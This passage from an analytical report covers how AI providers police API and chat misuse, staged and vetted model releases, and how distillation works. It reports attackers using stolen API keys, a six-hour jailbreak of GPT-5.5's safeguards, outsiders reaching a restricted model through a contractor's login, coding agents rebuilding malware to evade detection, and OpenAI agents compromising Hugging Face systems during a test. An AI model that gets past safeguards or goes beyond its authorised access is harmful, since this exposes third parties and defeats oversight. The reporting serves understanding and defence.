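Linking accounts doesn't help if the attacker divides the work between companies. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the Bangladeshi operator probably took the image prompts to other firms' models. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine harmless-looking steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, but OpenAI can directly observe only the steps taken on its own systems.

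An API customer that serves many people creates the opposite problem, because one account combines many users. Suppose a single app sends 100,000 of the million exchanges. It will produce about 100 false flags, and the number will often vary by ten or so from one period to the next. Ten harmful requests from one user would raise the total to about 110, which the provider could not distinguish from chance. If the app attached a stable label to each user's requests, the provider could count flags per person, and the calculation would be the same as for chat.

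### From a flag to a suspension

OpenAI already asks API customers for such a label, which it calls a safety identifier, but does not require one.

When an API customer's requests to GPT-5 or a later model repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the whole organisation's access to the model. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily cut off the organisation. If the customer supplies identifiers for its users, OpenAI may block only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings.

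Many businesses that build on the API have a strong reason to identify and police their own users, since one abusive user could get their product shut down. Chat has no intermediary to share this work. However, a dishonest reseller can attach a new identifier to every request, so that the provider sees what look like thousands of people who each asked one question.

Blocking one person is also hard to do well. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so a user blocked by mistake stays blocked unless the customer assigns them a new identifier. A user who was rightly blocked may open another account with the customer, which OpenAI asks customers to prevent. Chat providers also face people who return under another name, but they can look for them directly.

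On both interfaces, providers have milder options than suspending or banning an account. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or withhold only advanced biology or cybersecurity help. It reserves suspension and bans for cases of greater concern. It also admits that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" in fields where attackers and defenders ask similar questions. The thresholds vary between its products.

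Serious cases often need human investigators as well. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page on the team that does this work, lists tips from partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. The investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. Once Anthropic has established what an account was doing, and if possible who was behind it, it bans the account and uses the findings to improve its detection.

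### Which interface abusers used

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules. It found them through automated safeguards and its investigators' work. The figure is not broken down by interface. The case studies in its September 2026 report show more about how people accessed the model, and many of the most serious cases involved coding agents or software that called the API.

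Stolen API keys appear repeatedly in the cybersecurity cases. A French-speaking activist used them to run an entire month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist wrote a program to find exposed keys in public software packages, check that they worked and rotate between them, so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

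Another Russian-speaking group stole an AI company's keys for several providers' models by tricking the company's testing system. It then tried the same approach on about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed to reach the unreleased Claude model it was after.

Other abusers worked through coding agents. A Russian espionage operator directed much of a campaign against Ukrainian and European governments through customised workflows in Claude Code. If security software detected the operator's malware, the agents altered and rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The firm behind the Malaysian election operation used Claude Code to build dashboards for managing about 1,000 fake social media accounts. Anthropic controlled the interface in these cases, but users could still automate a great deal.

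Most of the cyber operations in the report went beyond asking a chatbot questions. In several, AI agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and copied data with little supervision, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In other cases, people used Claude conversationally to help write malware and phishing kits. Workers for Russian state media used it to turn source material into articles and broadcast captions. Anthropic doesn't always specify the interface for this kind of work, but a chat window would have been enough for much of it.

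These cases show what determined abusers can do with automation, but they don't establish that the API attracts more misuse than chat. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they aren't typical. They also include only detected abuse. A program that runs for weeks leaves thousands of requests for investigators to connect, while a person who gets two dangerous answers from a chatbot and closes the account may leave almost no evidence. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. That may be because their additional safeguards work, or because other misuse went undetected.

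The stolen keys are better evidence of one specific weakness in API access. An attacker with a stolen key can skip the provider's account checks and hide among a legitimate customer's traffic. Shorter-lived keys and limits on which network addresses can use them would reduce this risk without withdrawing the API from ordinary businesses.

### Testing one interface and drawing conclusions about the other

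Outside researchers often test models through an API, and their results may not match what chat users see if the provider applies different safeguards to each interface. This possible mismatch was central to a dispute in autumn 2026 over the accuracy of models' answers about elections, although the dispute did not concern deliberate misuse.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The research firm Dewey Digital put common voter questions, taken from Google's search suggestions, to seven AI services and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three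 of Claude's voting answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive during a nonprofit's test because part of the test used its developer interface, NPR reported in November 2026 in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web.

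In January 2024, about 50 experts tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces "don't always provide the same answers" as the web chatbots.

If the nonprofit's web results were as close to its API results as it says, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Gardner gives no separate figures for the two interfaces, so the size of any difference is unknown. Anthropic's explanation also would not reassure voters who use another company's app built on the API, because they would lack the same safeguards unless that company had added its own.

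## Releasing to the chat product first and to vetted users first

A provider that is unsure of its safeguards can release a new model in stages, either by interface or by user. Staging by interface usually means putting the model in the provider's own chat product and coding agent before the API, which delays heavy automation and other companies' products built on the model. Staging by user means giving the model to a few vetted organisations before selling it more widely. Supporters of both methods expect the provider to notice harms while few people can cause them, and defenders to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

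### GPT-2 and the GPT-3 waiting list

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. In February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it let four academic institutions study the larger models.

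When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so the last stage of the release probably added little danger. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought it too unreliable to use alone.

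The nine months produced useful research, but OpenAI could not have extended them for long. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI also could not reverse a stage, because each one put more weights online.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. In June 2020 it opened an API to people it chose from a waiting list, and it reviewed the applications they built before those could go live. OpenAI explained that API sales would help pay for its research, that few companies could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that it could restrict access later if people misused the model.

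OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. The following March, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, it wrote that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3. It had worried most about disinformation campaigns, but the actual misuse was much more varied and included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Staged release did reveal harms that OpenAI had not expected to be common, but this took many months of use by outside customers.

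### Chat before the API

OpenAI opened GPT-3's API more than two years before it released ChatGPT, but it reversed that order for two of its strongest models of 2026. On 5 February, it gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-5.3-Codex but withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, according to *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the "Critical" rating it later gave Astra. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could automate a whole cyberattack and described its restrictions as a precaution.

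Subscribers could already script their use of Codex, as Willison had shown in November 2025, so the restriction mainly limited volume and kept the model out of other companies' products.

OpenAI again held back API access when it released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April. It said it was still working with customers on "the safety and security requirements for serving it at scale". It released the model in the API the next day.

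OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), updated that day, describes both the optional safety identifiers and agreements with API customers that handle a lot of security or coding work. Some agreements let OpenAI keep material that its classifiers flag as a severe cybersecurity risk, so its staff can investigate. Others provide for sharing information about threats instead. Most API customers, who do little security work, kept their existing arrangements.

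Companies negotiate agreements like these before a launch, and they can't learn much from one day of public use. OpenAI probably used the day to finish preparing the API. It could have done the same by launching everything a day later, though ChatGPT subscribers would have had to wait too.

Chat-first release is easier to justify when a provider expects its safeguards to raise many false alarms. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, launched with Astra in September, can pause harmless tasks by mistake. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that people using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, whereas a task running through the API stops. A false alarm delays ChatGPT and Codex users by a few seconds, but an API customer may lose a night's work. A provider can therefore tune a new monitor with less disruption on its own products, where somebody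 is usually present to respond to the alert.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws with almost no human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

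Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

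Partners could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API and three cloud services. Anthropic therefore started with API access, which OpenAI had withheld in February. This made sense because an operating system has too much code to search for flaws through a chat window. Automation makes searching for flaws easier for both attackers and defenders. OpenAI dealt with this by delaying automated access for everyone, while Anthropic offered it only to customers it had chosen.

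On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, but wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no one else who had.

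A week later, on 9 June, it got around the problem by releasing two models, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for trusted partners, according to the personal website mythos.one. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a member of the public who asked for help with an attack would at least not get it from the strongest model. Mythos 5 did not have this restriction in some fields.

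### Tiers of trusted access

OpenAI had begun vetting security professionals in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why by noting that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from a thief who has stolen the code. A classifier that sees only the request can't tell the two apart. With Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI meant to resolve this by checking the person's identity. It also invited some research teams to apply for more permissive models.

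By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit for the flaw, either ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a program that checks for vulnerable versions, or OpenAI's software flagged the chat. For an approved defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but still refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to a smaller group, also prepared that attack and tested it successfully on a local system.

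OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and it was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5. In August OpenAI introduced two new tiers within a wider programme called Daybreak, The Stack reported. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards for defensive work. Members of Daybreak Red can also use a model trained specifically for security to carry out authorised attacks, such as testing a client's network. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

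The looser safeguards make a member's account more valuable to thieves. OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to set up a physical security key by 1 September. This small device proves who is logging in, but it doesn't protect a company's API keys.

Anthropic also uses tiered access. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels and moved Glasswing's members into the level called Specialized Access. Vetted security teams can use Mythos 5.1. They also get looser safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which anyone can buy with standard safeguards.

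### Astra, Fable and Mythos

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in several ways. It first delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it tested safeguards. On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited group of Daybreak organisations and promised access "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to add Daybreak Blue members later.

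Subscribers who paid for early access to new models objected to waiting behind security customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within hours for the "messy rollout". The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *奥尔特曼致歉"GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱"* (2026) that OpenAI offered paying users one usage-limit reset for each day they went without Astra from 4 September. By 5 September OpenAI had opened the model to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users in Codex and its Work product.

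Anthropic no longer makes the public wait for its strongest model. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

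| Model (2026) | First users | Who waited, and how long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February | Paying ChatGPT users | API customers, for full access |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | About 50 organisations | About 150 more until 2 June; the public got Fable 5 on 9 June |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | Paying ChatGPT and Codex users | API customers, one day |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Some Daybreak organisations | Paying ChatGPT users, about two days |
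| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Everyone, with Fable's safeguards | Nobody, but Mythos requires approval |

Staged release has gradually turned into permanent tiers of access. In 2019 OpenAI expected to give everyone the same model eventually, whereas Anthropic may never release Mythos 5.2 to the public without Fable's safeguards. This makes it more important how users are vetted and less important whether chat or API access comes first.

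### What providers learned during the delays

OpenAI learned a good deal about GPT-3 from public use, but the short delays of 2026 could hardly have worked the same way. In its note about opening GPT-5.5's API, OpenAI mentions no misuse discovered the day before, and a careful attacker might not have started by then.

Providers also learn little from vetted users about how criminals will behave. Banks and software companies can report that a model is unusually good at finding flaws, or that its safeguards interrupt their work. They are unlikely to run a fraud or disguise an attack as schoolwork. A public chat product does attract people who do these things, but the provider still learns little from it about abuse that depends on resellers or on the volume of requests an API allows.

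Most of the weaknesses OpenAI has described were found through deliberate testing. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a single jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final ones worked because OpenAI had sent it a wrongly configured version. Outside testers hired for other testing campaigns also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the serious ones they had verified.

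Anthropic planned to learn from one model before releasing another. In April it said it would test new cybersecurity safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model, which was less dangerous than Mythos Preview, so an attacker would gain less if a safeguard failed. This seems a better use of a delay than waiting for vetted companies to misbehave, and it also lets a provider measure how often the safeguards block honest customers.

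### The defenders' head start

The case for releasing to vetted users first depends more on giving defenders a head start than on observing how the model is used. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, and those who had tried it before the announcement had it for several weeks longer. In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May.

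These findings seem mostly real. *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed over 90%. The security firm VulnCheck was more critical, noting that Claude had supplied the severity ratings and describing one group of findings that included three false positives, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability. Even a real flaw may not matter if attackers can't reach the code that contains it.

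Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and only 97, or 6%, had a confirmed patch. Many of those reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. But in November Infosecurity Magazine reported, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, which puts the fixed share at about 4%. The ledger does not show how many flaws large partners fixed in their own software, where paid engineers can make the fixes without waiting for volunteers.

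A head start helps only those who can act on it. Anthropic concluded in May that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit on progress. In June it began moving some of its support to this work, and many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches. OpenAI has sometimes aimed its help at particular victims. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in API credits, Daybreak access and technical help. OpenAI says their teams used this support to develop patches while the water kept running.

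The time defenders have also depends on competitors. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Three months later OpenAI released Astra, with safeguards. OpenAI had warned in February that capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use it instead, so any staged release can protect defenders only until then.

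### The breach of Mythos Preview

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes how a small group on a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and got in through the systems of one of Anthropic's suppliers. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's earlier practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services.

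The members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. But Bloomberg reported about two weeks after the launch that the group had used the model continuously and still had access. Because the weights had stayed on Anthropic's servers, the company could still cut the group off. But the group had got past the restriction on its first day, apparently with little more than a contractor's login and a good guess.

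Adding organisations makes such a failure more likely. If each had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the programme, the chance of at least one breach would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The real chance depends on each organisation's security, so Anthropic's requirements for new partners matter, but no plausible requirement would keep the risk low across hundreds of thousands of organisations. A provider with that many has to assume that some trusted accounts belong to the wrong people and monitor trusted accounts too.

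Another Fortune (2026) article on the breach argued that AI can now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders are left exposed. If so, an intruder could do considerable damage with only brief unauthorised access. Anthropic was lucky that this group apparently had no interest in attacking anyone, and the next intruder may behave differently.

### Safety, money and computing capacity

A staged release can also help a provider sell its own products, attract publicity or ration scarce computing power. OpenAI gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason when it launched GPT-3's API. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) attribute the restricted releases of that period to both commercial concerns and growing worries about misuse.

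Releasing a model in a chat product before the API gives the provider's own coding agent a temporary advantage. Programmers who wanted GPT-5.3-Codex in February had to use OpenAI's tools, because rival products that depend on the API could not offer it. OpenAI gave up some API sales by waiting, and there is no evidence that it delayed API access to gain this advantage. The one-day gap for GPT-5.5 would have been too short for the advantage to matter much.

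Capacity is a more plausible partial reason for restricting Mythos Preview. After the free credits, Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 2.5 times what mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026) lists for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A model that expensive may have been hard to serve to millions of people. But Anthropic could have saved computing power through the price or usage limits. Limited capacity doesn't explain why it chose customers by how many people an attack on their software would harm, or why it gave them up to $100 million of free use.

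Delaying Astra is good evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously, because the delay was costly. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents, during a cybersecurity test, compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer. Once the model was out, however, commercial pressure worked against releasing it in stages. Paying subscribers complained, OpenAI compensated them for each day they waited, and the wait ended within about two days.

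The safety and capacity reasons for a gradual release also overlap. OpenAI monitors every Astra request that involves tools, at "significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). A provider that releases such a model gradually may be waiting for enough computers to run the safeguards as well as the model.

### Refused work and who counts as trusted

Much of the burden of restricted access falls on defenders outside the trusted group. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cybersecurity abilities would stop some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They could also interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to security.

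OpenAI has asked its advisory Cyber Frontier Risk Council where its restrictions get in the way. The council recommended leaving much vulnerability research open to all users if it concerned their own systems, open-source software or a laboratory, and produced something defensive, such as a tested patch. It said more advanced work might be too risky to open to everyone but remained important for verified defenders. Under these recommendations, many small security teams would not have to apply for access, though the model would have to judge whether a user really owns the system.

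Vetting also lets private companies decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Anthropic chose Glasswing's first partners itself, and they were mostly large American companies. It is reasonable to start with companies whose software runs in millions of homes, but they probably already have security departments. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program needs help more. Anthropic lets such maintainers apply for access, and it donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

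OpenAI replies that clear conditions and automated checks give defenders access "without requiring OpenAI to centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves". An application process does spread access more widely than a list of invited partners, but OpenAI still writes the conditions and can change them. When an OpenAI error disrupted some vetted users' access, the company apologised and asked them to apply again, but warned that reapplying did not guarantee they would get it back. A security team that relies on the looser safeguards therefore has to plan for the possibility of losing them.

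Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects like Glasswing. Governments can also overrule a provider's choices. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both. Fable 5.1 was on general sale by 1 September.

### Outside researchers

Academics who study AI safety may have no systems to defend and no product to sell, so programmes for security companies suit them poorly. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what model access researchers needed. They found that researchers chose projects partly by which models they could access, and had dropped some projects because they lacked access. This lack of access particularly affected research on behaviour that appears only in the largest models.

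Researchers' needs differ greatly by field. Those measuring what a model can do can often just send it many prompts and read the answers. An API lets them automate this, so a chat-first release delays even the simplest large study, though a day's wait is trivial. Researchers who want to explain why a model gives an answer may need to see and change its internal calculations, which neither chat nor an API allows. Many of those interviewed expected such methods to become important for safety testing if they matured, but disagreed about how likely that was.

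Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" for trusted people and projects. It would show logits, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions of a model available, and provide related models of different sizes and more information about how they were trained. OpenAI has since moved the other way on its ordinary API, withdrawing logprobs from its strongest models and closing its fine-tuning service. The same features help people copy a model or weaken its safeguards, and Bucknall and Trager accept that a research API would need strong security. Offering the research API only to vetted researchers would extend what OpenAI and Anthropic already do for security teams.

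Providers let some outsiders test models before release. Nearly 200 early partners tried GPT-5.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research ran safety tests on it. Anthropic said it would favour safety testers, among other groups, in later expansions of Glasswing. These arrangements produce useful findings, including the six-hour jailbreak, but the company usually chooses the testers and often the questions. A researcher who doubts a provider's claims about a restricted model has to persuade that provider to grant access or rely on what it publishes, as VulnCheck did with Anthropic's ledger.

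## How a model's outputs become training data for another model

Vetting and staged release determine who may use a model, but every approved user still receives text that they could use for distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but providers object when competitors use paid access to distil their models.

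### From prompts to a trained student

To train a small model to solve school mathematics problems as well as a frontier model, a company first chooses prompts. It might take ten thousand problems from textbooks, or write a few dozen and have a model generate thousands more in the same style. The small model will improve mainly on the kinds of question the prompts cover, so training on algebra problems won't improve its geometry much.

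The company then sends the prompts to the teacher, often several times each, and saves the replies. Some will be wrong or hard to read, so it has to filter them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a thorough filtering process. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. For some questions that a simple rule couldn't check, another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, compared the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

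Filtering can make the training data better than the teacher's typical reply. If a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one correct solution in about 94% of cases, and the student is trained only on the correct solutions.

The last step is fine-tuning. The student has already learned general language from an enormous amount of text. The training software now adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's reply more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

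### Matching probabilities and copying text

In the classical form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns, including those of wrong answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained models this way in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Given a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The student can learn from this difference that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which it could not learn from the label "car" alone.

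Such probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training much, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature. The teacher computes a logit zᵢ for each possible answer i, and its probability at temperature T is:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the logits for car, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 95%, 5% and 0.6%. At T = 5 they are 52%, 29% and 19%. The student computes its own probabilities pᵢ at the same temperature, and training reduces this loss:

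loss = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

A developer that also knows the correct answers can add the ordinary loss for predicting them. It then multiplies the loss above by T², because raising the temperature reduces that loss's effect on the weights by roughly the same factor.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146, but a small network also trained to match the large one's probabilities made 74. They then removed every 3 from this student network's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

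A language model makes a similar choice at every position in a text, among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two ways of distilling translation models, which *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) still describes as the standard ones for translation. If cⱼ stands for the prompt and all the tokens before position j, the loss for matching the teacher's full distribution adds up every token k at every position:

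full loss = −Σⱼ Σₖ q(k | cⱼ) log p(k | cⱼ)

The loss for training on the teacher's text needs only yⱼ, the token the teacher actually wrote at each position:

text loss = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | cⱼ)

Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss computed from the teacher's full probabilities is about 0.74. If the student is trained only on sampled text, the sample will usually be "Canberra", for a loss of 0.69, and occasionally "Sydney" (0.92) or "Melbourne" (2.30). Over many samples these losses also average about 0.74. Sampled text therefore trains the student toward the same probabilities, but the copyist needs more of it.

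Today's closed interfaces mostly let developers train only on the text a model produces. The full distillation loss requires the probability of every token at every position, and OpenAI's leading models no longer return any probabilities. The Interconnects newsletter essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes the same point and suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for what developers now do.

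Student models lose surprisingly little when they train on a teacher model's text instead of its probabilities. Kim and Rush trained students on only the top-scoring translation from the teacher's search, although it typically accounted for just 1% to 3% of the teacher's total probability. This worked better than matching probabilities word by word for English to German, and about as well for Thai to English.

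### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023 two academic teams turned Meta's LLaMA models into chatbots resembling OpenAI's. One team bought its training data through OpenAI's API. The other used conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They used these as examples to get OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more, and collected 52,000 for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA on this data to make Alpaca, which took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers on tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. But Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often. For example,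 it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

LMSYS trained *Vicuna* (2023) on about 70,000 conversations downloaded from ShareGPT, a website where people shared their exchanges with ChatGPT, so it did not need OpenAI's API to collect the data. It removed some inappropriate or poor conversations and split long ones to fit the model. Alpaca's examples each had one instruction and one answer, whereas the ShareGPT conversations also contained follow-up questions from real users. Training cost about $140 for a 7-billion-weight model and $300 for a 13-billion-weight one.

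The Vicuna team had GPT-4 score several chatbots on 80 questions, in categories including role-play, estimation and coding. The larger Vicuna model's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 rated its answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

If OpenAI had offered text-davinci-003 only through a chat window, Alpaca's training data would have taken longer to collect. At one answer a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need 108 days to collect 52,000 answers, and ten people would need 11. Vicuna's data collection would not have changed, because it depended on ChatGPT being popular enough for people to post their conversations. A chat-only policy might even encourage people to post them.

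Interconnects predicts that companies that regard distillation as an extreme risk will restrict their models to first-party products. Vicuna suggests that other developers could still train on chats that users share publicly, but they would be limited to the questions those users happened to ask. A developer that wants 100,000 solutions to hard geometry problems won't find them on a site like ShareGPT, but could get them through an API, where it chooses every prompt.

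DeepSeek's training set for R1 had about 800,000 examples, roughly 15 times as many as Alpaca's. Restricting automation therefore hinders copying on that scale more than it would have hindered Alpaca.

### Copied style and missing knowledge

After Alpaca and Vicuna, it seemed that anyone could copy a leading model for a few hundred dollars. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations. They collected this data from ShareGPT, chatbots on public Discord servers and an existing research dataset, without using OpenAI's API. About 70 paid raters then compared the imitations' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to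 or better than ChatGPT's.

Results on standard tests were much worse. Training LLaMA on the broad mixture of conversations lowered its scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Its scores rose when Gudibande and colleagues trained it on 6,000 short questions and answers that they had ChatGPT generate to resemble the test.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
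|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

The raters were apparently responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the imitation trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the imitation. When asked to compare two machine learning algorithms, the imitation gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

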